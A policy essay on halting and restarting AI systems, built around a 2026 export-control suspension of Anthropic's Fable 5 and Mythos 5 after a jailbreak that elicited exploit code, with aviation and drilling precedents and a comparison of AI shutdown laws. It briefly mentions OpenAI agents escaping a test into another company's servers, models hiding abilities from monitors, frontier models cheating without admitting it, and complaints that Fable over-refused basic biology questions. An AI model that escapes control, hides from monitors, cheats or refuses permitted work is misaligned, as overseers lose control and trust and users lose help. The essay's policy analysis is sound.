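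Legion might have been able to continue its lawsuit. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off its No Fly List and argued that his lawsuit was over. The Supreme Court disagreed because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on the list. Legion could have made the same argument, since Lutnick had expressly reserved the right to reimpose the controls. But once a start-up has its tools back, it has little reason to pay lawyers to settle a question for the whole industry.

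Customers are still a useful backstop when a developer prefers to negotiate, and shareholders can be another. In *Ex parte Young*, the Northern Pacific's shareholders brought the case because its directors thought the new fares were unjust but were afraid of the penalties. Customers and shareholders can only act if they know about the order. *Harvard Law Review* notes that Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, a week before Legion sued. A developer that intends to negotiate quietly should at least disclose the order, as Econet did in Zimbabwe.

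### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came back

Government officials and Anthropic held intense daily talks after the shutdown, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, but he didn't mention Fable.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which also let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" (the danger that an export ends up with the wrong people) and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He kept the right to change the list of approved institutions "at any time".

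Mythos returned to service before Fable, although it had fewer safeguards. It had a small number of known users, whom officials could check, whereas anyone could open an account and use Fable.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. The next day Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide on its own platforms, and the cloud platforms followed soon after. The main technical change was the new classifier, which Anthropic said blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 model answers instead. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases Fable might give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

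*Fable's Return and Fallout* relays complaints from some users that Fable was worse after it returned to service, because it now refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding work.

Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign staff to work with the government's testers. It said it would quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, dedicate teams and computing power to joint research, and help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry.

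According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the controls if the company failed to keep its commitments or if circumstances changed.

### Whether negotiation replaced review

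Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case for the order as a conservative measure, in which the government stops the export first and settles the technical merits later. That is a reasonable way to handle an emergency, but nobody outside the negotiations ever settled the technical or legal merits.

Negotiation had advantages. The models were back in service in under three weeks, and Anthropic and the government worked together on a fix, which a judge could not have designed. A company that won in court might still have had to repair a jailbreak and deal with an angry regulator. Some of the commitments also required little change from Anthropic, since it had already been giving the government models to test for nearly two years.

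However, a court might not have been much slower. In the drilling case *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, discussed below, a judge suspended a national moratorium 15 days after the lawsuit began. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) doubted that Anthropic's order would survive a challenge, partly because Commerce had used its authority in such an ad hoc way. Commerce never had to defend its reading of the law, so it can use the same reading against another developer.

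The deal also went well beyond the jailbreak in one model that had supposedly caused the halt, since it included promises about future models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says the conditions "read as the price of getting back online". Anthropic may have accepted them gladly, since it had called for stronger government testing before the order was issued. But Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that open hostility with the administration could obstruct the company's stock-market listing. A company losing sales every day can't easily refuse extra terms, so outsiders can't tell which promises Anthropic made freely.

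Other developers also cannot tell what they would have to do to return their own models to service. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", but he published no standard for approval.

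### Grounding and returning the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have a much clearer way of ending a halt. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the model on 11 March, Europe's regulator on 12 March, and the FAA on 13 March. The FAA acted on preliminary evidence, before anyone had formally established the cause.

The main defect was in software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing rewrote it to compare two sensors and to let pilots overpower it more easily. The FAA flew its own tests and published the proposed repairs for comment. It had approved the original design, so it also had reason to want outside review of the new one, and experts from NASA and the US Air Force took part. The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, after 20 months.

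The FAA never promised a date for the 737 MAX's return to service. Boeing had hoped for a return in 2019, but that December the agency's head told the company its timetable was unrealistic. A fixed date would have pressured the agency to accept whatever repair was ready.

The FAA grounded the Boeing 787 in January 2013 after two battery incidents and let it fly again about three months later with a modified battery system. Investigators still didn't know exactly why the batteries had failed, but the new system could contain a fire and vent the smoke outside. This is a helpful precedent for AI because a developer may be unable to explain why a prompt made its model produce dangerous output, but can still show that the prompt no longer does.

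The comparison slightly favours aviation, because engineers can specify an aircraft's behaviour far more completely than anyone can specify a language model's. Passengers could also fly on other planes during those 20 months, while an AI model would be obsolete after a halt that long.

### The drilling moratorium in *Hornbeck v. Salazar*

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing an enormous spill. The Interior Department stopped deepwater drilling for six months while it worked on new safety rules. Hornbeck Offshore, which supplied ships to the rigs, sued along with other service companies. Like Legion, they depended on an activity that the government had ordered someone else to stop.

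In June a judge suspended what he called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". Perez recounts that the judge faulted the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had exploded. The department's report had also given the impression that outside experts supported the moratorium, but several of them said they did not.

In July, about three weeks after the companies won, the department withdrew the moratorium and issued another with much the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt and ordered it to pay more than $500,000 in legal fees. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed that decision because the injunction had covered only the first moratorium and did not bar the department from imposing a new one.

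An agency that loses in court because of weak reasoning should be able to try again with better evidence, or a clerical failure could keep a dangerous system running. But a developer that wins may get to run its system for only a few weeks before the agency orders another halt. A judge can reduce that risk by requiring the agency to identify new findings before it issues a similar order.

An agency can prolong a halt after it officially ends by delaying permits. The department lifted the second moratorium in October 2010, but companies needed permits under the new rules to resume drilling, and the department was slow to decide on them. In February 2011 the same judge ordered it to rule on five applications within 30 days. Perez cites research finding that deepwater permits fell by about 71 per cent, that rigs left the Gulf and that two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

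### What a return procedure should state

| | Boeing 737 MAX | Deepwater drilling | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Software that trusted one faulty sensor | General doubts about all deepwater rigs | Not stated in the order |
| Proof of repair | New software, tests and pilot training | Compliance with new safety rules | A new filter, with no published standard |
| Who verified it | The FAA, with outside experts | The Interior Department | Commerce's testing centre, according to Anthropic |
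| Deadline for a decision | None | None for permits until a judge set one | None |

None of these cases is a complete model. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none with complete rules on stopping and resuming. But together the cases suggest what an agency should put in writing when it halts a system, or within a day or two if an urgent danger leaves no time to write it first.

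The conditions for returning a system to service should begin with a specific description of the defect. "Fable writes working exploits when asked to fix insecure code" gives engineers something to repair, while "Fable can be jailbroken" does not, since someone can probably jailbreak every model. Just Security urged Commerce to publish both the threat and the steps needed to address it. Anthropic's proposed scale could help, because it rates jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how much work each attack needs and how easily others could find the method. The agency should set the final rating, since a developer has an interest in a low one.

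The agency also has to say what would prove that the repair works, and a percentage alone isn't enough. Suppose the standard is that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts may get through. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance that 300 independent attempts would all fail is about 5 per cent (0.99 to the power of 300). A tester who tries 300 different rewordings without success can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. This much testing is a minimum, because real attackers will look for rewordings the tester missed. They can also keep trying. At a rate of 1 per cent, an attacker who makes 69 independent attempts has a better than even chance of getting through at least once. The standard should therefore also cover what an attacker gains from a successful attempt and whether the developer suspends accounts that keep trying.

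Someone other than the developer should test a repaired model before it returns to service. The Commerce Department's testing centre has the expertise, but it belongs to the department that issued the June order. If the centre published its results, the department would have to justify keeping a repaired model offline, and the developer couldn't exaggerate how well the model had done. For a long or disputed halt, a second laboratory should check the centre's work, much as outside experts did for the 737 MAX.

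The deadline should apply to the agency's decision rather than to the system's return. Once the developer submits a repair, the agency might have seven days to accept it or explain in writing which test it failed. If the agency misses the deadline, it would be safer to send the case to a judge at once than to let the halt lapse, which might release a dangerous model because a small office was busy. The agency would have to prove to the judge that the halt is still necessary, and the developer would keep the system off until the judge ruled.

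A system that passes should come back without unrelated conditions. If the government wants early access to every future model, it should ask Congress for a law that applies to all developers, rather than obtain a promise from one whose product it has halted. To halt the system again, it should have to issue a new order that names a new defect or a failed repair. Lutnick's reservation about changed circumstances required neither, so Anthropic's customers got Fable back without knowing what might lead to another halt.

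## Writing the rules: statutes and bills compared

Commerce Secretary Lutnick had to use export law to halt Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because no American statute written for AI lets an official stop a system that is already running. Some other countries have such laws, and American lawmakers and researchers have proposed several. Most of these specify who can order a halt but leave out much of what a developer would need to know, such as whether it may object and how the halt ends.

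### Perez's four questions

Perez suggests asking four questions about any power to stop a machine. What can people stop, how quickly, and with what side effects? Who has the authority to stop it, and how can others contest the decision? What evidence is enough? Whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence? The questions are easy to answer for an escalator's red button, because anyone may press it and anyone can see when a rider is trapped.

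In June 2026, the only clear point was that Anthropic could cut off access within hours. Commerce's authority was doubtful, and the two sides disagreed about whether a narrow jailbreak was enough evidence. There was no rule on whether Amazon's, Anthropic's or a government laboratory's findings should prevail. Perez considers the dispute over whose knowledge counts the central issue in the episode.

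Perez also searched forty laws, technical standards and company policies on AI for rules about stopping. Only seven contain binding rules: the EU's AI Act, two Korean acts, two sets of Chinese measures, Vietnam's AI law and a Californian act on labelling AI content. The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover delaying or halting a model's development or release, but not halting a model already in use.

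The count makes halt powers look rarer than they are. Thirteen of the forty are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, and Perez left out laws that are not mainly about AI. Italy restricted ChatGPT under data-protection law, for example, and Commerce halted Fable under export law. Few governments, however, have written rules for using their halt powers.

### The main instruments side by side

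A dash in the table means the halt provision itself doesn't address the point. A country's general administrative law may still provide for an appeal or a penalty.

| Instrument | Who can order a halt | Trigger | What the developer decides | Appeal | Penalty | How the halt ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | A national authority or the EU's AI Office | A system presents a risk and breaches the act | How to fix it, usually within 15 working days at most | A right to respond, then the courts | Varies; the AI Office can impose daily penalties | The system complies, or the Commission finds the measure unjustified |
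| EU AI Act, Article 82 | A national authority or the AI Office | A high-risk system obeys the act but still presents a risk | How to remove the risk | A right to respond, then the courts | Varies; the AI Office can impose daily penalties | The risk is gone |
| EU AI Act, Articles 93 and 101 | The European Commission | A halt is "necessary and appropriate" | Whether to offer commitments instead | The EU courts | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | – |
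| Korea, Article 60 | The head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Whether it has "good cause" to refuse | – | – | – |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | The competent state agency | A serious incident | Which measure to take before an order arrives | – | – | – |
| China's 2023 generative AI rules | The relevant regulators | The provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious | How to make corrections | – | – | – |
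| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Only the developer | Conditions in the developer's own safety plan | Almost everything | – | Civil penalties | – |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | The US Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident" has occurred | How to carry out the order | To the Secretary within 48 hours, or to a court within 60 days | Up to $20 million a day | – |

The last column is nearly empty. Lawmakers have thought much harder about stopping AI systems than about restarting them.

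### Systems and models in the EU AI Act

The EU has separate rules for an AI system, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool, and for the general-purpose model it runs on.

*Article 79* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a national authority to evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If the authority finds a breach of the act, it tells the company to fix, withdraw or recall the system within a set period, normally no longer than 15 working days. The authority itself restricts the system only if the company fails to act. Other EU countries and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the breach involves a practice the act bans. Under the EU's general rules on product checks, the authority must give its exact reasons and, unless the matter is urgent, allow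 the company at least ten working days to respond beforehand.

Under this procedure, a developer learns what is wrong and can choose how to fix it, which is far more than Anthropic got in June. The procedure is slow for an emergency, although 15 working days is the maximum and an authority could set a much shorter deadline.

Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the act but are still dangerous. A developer cannot answer an order under this article by proving compliance. That is sensible, because lawmakers can't foresee every danger.

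Articles 79 and 82 of the EU AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026, a general start date that recent amendments left unchanged, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026). But Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the amendments postponed the duties on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter, which define high-risk systems, require a "stop" button, and require businesses to suspend a system they think is risky. Article 82 will therefore probably have little use until late 2027. Authorities can meanwhile use Article 79 against banned practices and breaches of the new transparency rules.

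The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose provider developed the underlying model, which would normally include ChatGPT and Claude. Before the office finds that a company has broken the rules, it must send the company its preliminary findings and explain the measures it is considering. It can accept a company's commitments and make them binding. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover to enforce its decisions, and the EU's Court of Justice can review them.

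The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The request is binding, because Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring it. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission may talk to the provider first and make any promised safeguards binding. If it had handled the Fable jailbreak, it could have asked for a fix and then made Anthropic's new classifier an enforceable commitment.

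Under Article 93, however, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk before it can demand safeguards against that risk, but oddly, the article sets no such condition for withdrawing a model. EU courts require measures to be proportionate, which should prevent the worst results, but developers cannot tell from the article what evidence would be enough for the Commission to have their model withdrawn.

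### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea leaves the developer the most room to refuse. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central agency can ask a company to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply "in the absence of good cause", but the article does not define good cause. A company might have good cause if switching off a hospital's system would kill patients. It might also claim good cause because it thinks the agency has exaggerated the danger, and it would then be judging whether the request is justified while the system keeps running.

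A second weakness of Korea's act is that the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency may order a company to use one it never had to install. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the central government would work in an emergency. A newer Korean act, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to stop or correct a violation of its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

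Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. Article 12 requires developers and providers to promptly fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities, so a developer that does nothing until an order arrives has already broken the law. The agency can also demand suspension, recall or reassessment "when necessary". Perez considers this the most complete division of responsibility in any national law surveyed, but Article 12 contains no appeal and no rule for resuming service.

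Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, where no other law sets the penalty, regulators issue warnings, criticise the company publicly or order corrections. They suspend the service if the company refuses to make corrections or the case is serious. The rules mainly concern illegal content, so the power to halt a service also helps the state control what models produce. Separate measures on human-like chatbots, in force since July 2026, require a provider that discovers a "major security threat" to limit or stop the service itself and keep the records. Fines under those measures reach only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), so an order to stop the service is more serious for a provider than a fine.

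### SB 1047 and American state law

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of any training under way, the model and every derivative they controlled. Operators of large computing clusters would sometimes have needed a similar ability. Developers would also have had to set out in advance when they would shut a model down, and to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure.

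The bill gave officials no emergency power to order a halt, so a developer would have decided for itself when to use its shutdown switch. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

California later passed SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require developers to report critical safety incidents, but neither gives the officials who receive the reports the power to halt anything. The Californian law that Perez does count is much narrower. If a customer alters a licensed AI system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours, but other customers are unaffected.

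### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. When Perez wrote in early October, the bill was with a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Moran was still its only cosponsor. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reported that lawmakers had not agreed on any federal framework for AI.

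**Who must comply.** The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It would apply only to companies that offer such systems to others and have at least $500 million in annual revenue from them. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

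The department would require companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut a system down. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order action after determining, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident "has occurred". The action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. A developer ordered to shut a system down could cite that phrase on appeal to argue that throttling would have been enough, but it could not throttle the system instead of shutting it down. The bill would require the Secretary to explain the order to Congress, but not to give the company written reasons.

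The company would have to keep the model's weights and telemetry (the records a system produces as it runs). This makes it possible to restore the model and to argue later about what went wrong. The company would also have to notify users as far as practicable, which would make a secret halt difficult. It would have to confirm that it had carried out the order, and the department would then verify this.

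The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a denial. The company would have an answer within a week, but from the same official who issued the order. Forty-eight hours is enough to point out a legal defect or a mistaken model name, but probably not to run and write up the kind of comparison that Anthropic published at the end of June.

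The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill doesn't require the company to wait for the Secretary's answer first, and the court could presumably grant a stay under its usual test. But the bill sets no deadline for the court. Only the company under the order can use this route, so a customer such as Legion would have to find another.

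**Penalties.** Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day, after notice and a hearing. The Secretary would have to consider the company's good faith. A minor violation or technical defect would not count if the company fixed it within 30 days of discovering it, which would help a developer that had overlooked one reseller. A company with annual revenue of $7.3 billion takes in $20 million a day, so the largest developers could afford the fine for a while. The Attorney General could also seek a court order, which would be harder to ignore.

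The bill sets no expiry date for orders and no conditions for returning a system to service. Wiretap law gives a company that obeys an order immunity from its customers' lawsuits, but the bill does not.

### Whether the June jailbreak would have counted

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as addressing the problems behind both the Fable order and the July breakout of OpenAI's agents. The Secretary probably could not have used the bill to halt Fable.

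A covered incident is one of four things: interference with a lawful shutdown instruction; unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage; a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; or a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Incidents during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or "other structured testing" do not count.

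Amazon's researchers were testing Fable when they gave it flawed code and asked for a fix, so the exclusion for testing would probably have settled the matter.

Suppose a criminal had used the same prompt instead. Fable hid nothing and resisted no shutdown, and nobody reported deaths or damage. The government's best argument would be loss of control, because the bill's examples include a system acting against its developer's instructions in a high-stakes setting. Anthropic had tried to stop Fable from writing exploits, but Fable was carrying out its user's request rather than pursuing a goal of its own, and a jailbreak is a person's misuse of a model. The Secretary would probably have had to wait until the misuse caused enormous damage, and would still have had to show that the model's conduct was unintended.

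It is less clear whether the law would cover the July breakout. OpenAI's agents were in an internal test when they escaped, so the company could argue that the exclusion for structured tests applied. The better reading is that a structured test ends when the agents break into another company's servers. Roll Call reported that CISA would decide which incidents the law covers, but the text lets the agency update only the definitions of covered companies and technology, so Congress would have to resolve the ambiguity.

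Passing the bill would not have prevented the June order either. Nothing in the bill would stop Commerce from using export law, so Lutnick could have sent the same letter.

In other cases the trigger is too broad, because concealment counts no matter how little harm it does. Perez cites a July 2026 report in which Britain's AI Security Institute found that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat and that none reliably admitted it. The bill excludes tests like these, but a model that hid a shortcut from a monitor during ordinary office work would seem to qualify. The Secretary could then order any proportionate action against it.

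### The case for and against the bill

Supporters say no law currently guarantees that a company can shut down its own most powerful systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, argues that reliable controls would let companies deploy AI faster, because "brakes are the reason cars go fast". Lieu's office also cites polling by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. That is strong support for the requirement, but it doesn't show how many voters want the Secretary of Homeland Security to control the shutdown.

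The requirement to maintain a working switch is the best part of the bill. It would give developers a reason to rehearse a halt before an emergency, and it would leave them in control of the switch instead of giving the government a remote one. The bill would also replace an improvised power with a named official, a list of triggers and a route to court.

Some supporters describe a broader power than the bill grants. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation says the government could act when a system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions credible risk only when describing the tools companies should build, and the Secretary can issue orders only after an incident.

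This is one of Perez's main objections. Perez also points out that the bill covers developers but not the cloud companies, chip operators or services that connect agents to tools, so an agent might keep running after its developer complies. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies too, since the bill would not cover a dangerous model from a company with $400 million in revenue unless CISA changed the threshold.

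People worried about government abuse object instead that the same Secretary decides whether an incident has occurred, chooses the remedy and hears the first appeal. A court can correct abuse, but the developer may lose weeks of business while waiting for a ruling.

### Three proposals for a better power

In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, a commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado proposes that the government treat jailbreaks like ordinary software flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the software's maker and allows time for a repair. The government would likewise give the developer written notice of a jailbreak and a fixed period to fix it, and would restrict the model only if the fix failed. Maldonado would make an exception for a credible risk of catastrophic harm. A public scale would rate each jailbreak's severity,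 and developers could appeal.

This would have suited the Fable jailbreak if Anthropic was right about the risk. But if the government was right, a dangerous model would have stayed online for over two weeks while Anthropic built its new classifier. The result therefore depends on who decides whether the risk is catastrophic.

Maldonado also wants the government to show, before it restricts a hosted American model, that people can't already get the same ability from downloadable or foreign models. If they can, a halt may just send users to models that no American agency can patch. The rule would prevent some pointless halts, but it could let each developer excuse a dangerous ability by pointing to another developer's model. Two models that can write the same exploit may still differ greatly in how much skill an attacker needs to use them.

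Rasser would have Congress create both an independent agency to test models and a separate legal power to act on its findings. The agency would check the claims behind an order, and the new power would mean officials no longer had to use export law to issue one. After a 72-hour check of an urgent claim, the agency could impose a temporary order, which would lapse unless the agency delivered a written decision within 30 days.

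Rasser's remedies have four levels:

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Conditions on deployment, narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions and required repairs |
| An acute national-security threat | An emergency order and a classified review |

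Anthropic would have put Fable in the table's first row, and the government would have put it in the third or fourth. They would still have disagreed, but the table would have given them a specific question for independent testers to answer.

To keep the agency independent, Rasser proposes fixed and staggered terms for its leaders, several competing evaluators, public funding instead of industry fees, and limits on moving between the agency and the companies. Rasser cites an estimate of about $84 million a year to properly equip the existing testing centre, which is little compared with the losses from one mistaken halt of a major model. But the proposal also includes a 30-day review before release, so developers would accept much more regulation in return for a fairer emergency process.

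The first of two layers in Perez's design would make systems easier to stop. Everyone who controls part of an agent's operation, including cloud companies, would have to maintain a way to stop it and agree on a plan before deployment. An agency could order them to act to prevent serious and imminent harm. In each order, the agency would give its reasons, identify the activity to stop, and state the conditions for resuming. The order would expire unless the agency showed a fresh need. Outside evaluators would have enforceable rights to inspect models and contest findings.

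The second layer is for cases where a stop fails. The law could require a delay before an agent's most dangerous actions become final, for example by holding a large transfer before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable. Institutions would also keep copies of essential records where no agent could reach them. These measures help even if nobody notices the danger in time, and they reduce the harm from a late or sudden halt.

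Perez's plan best fits agents that run across several companies' servers. But it would give the state power over firms that host many unrelated services, so a careless order could stop far more than one model. Perez tries to prevent this by requiring narrow orders, which only work if cloud companies can separate one customer's activity from another's.

### What each safeguard costs

Lawmakers can combine parts of these proposals, but almost every protection against wrongful halts makes missed halts somewhat more likely.

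| Safeguard | Error it reduces | Error it can increase |
|---|---|---|
| Court approval before a halt | Wrongful halts, especially retaliation | Missed halts, while the judge decides |
| Independent technical review | Wrongful halts based on weak evidence | Missed halts, if the order has to wait for the review |
| A narrow right to query errors | Wrongful halts caused by mistakes in the order | Missed halts, if the developer uses questions to stall |
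| A good-cause defence | Wrongful halts, including those that would endanger people | Missed halts, because the developer judges its own case |
| Automatic expiry | Long wrongful halts | Missed halts, if an order lapses while the danger remains |
| Publication of orders | Wrongful halts that nobody would otherwise challenge | Missed halts, if officials hold back to protect secrets |

Court approval protects best against an official with a grudge, who would have to defend the order to someone outside the government's chain of command. It protects less well against technical mistakes if the judge hears only the agency's side. Most halts can be delayed for an hour or a day while a court reviews them. When a halt can't wait, the agency can act first and go to the judge within 48 hours, as in an emergency wiretap.

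Technical review is better than a hearing at catching exaggerated claims about a jailbreak, but thorough testing takes longer, so review should usually follow an urgent order rather than delay it. Letting reviewers raise the alarm themselves can also reduce failures to halt dangerous systems. The EU's scientific panel, for example, can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, although it cannot compel a developer to give it access.

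A right to query errors has very little downside. The EU's one-hour rule for terrorist content already includes one, but none of the AI laws and bills in the first table explicitly includes one. A halt law could limit questions to defects such as a wrong model name or a missing legal basis, and require the developer to obey every part of the order that is clear.

A good-cause exception has the largest downside of any safeguard if the law leaves it as open as Korea's does. In the expected-loss model, it raises the chance that a developer refuses a warranted order, an error that matters most when the danger is greatest. Lawmakers could keep the exception's benefits by listing the causes that count, such as an immediate threat to a patient's life or a lack of control over the system. The developer should have to prove the cause, and the exception should cover only the affected use.

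Rasser's proposal should handle expiry more carefully. An order should lapse if the agency never produces a tested finding, because then nobody has shown that the system is dangerous. Once the agency produces one, the halt should last until a repair passes or a judge lifts it. Renewal should require new evidence or proof that the old danger remains. Otherwise, officials could keep reissuing the same order, as India's shutdown rules allow.

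Publishing the order doesn't delay the halt if the agency releases it when the halt takes effect. The need for secrecy is the main difficulty, but an order can name the dangerous ability without revealing how officials learned of it or which prompt gets past the safeguards.
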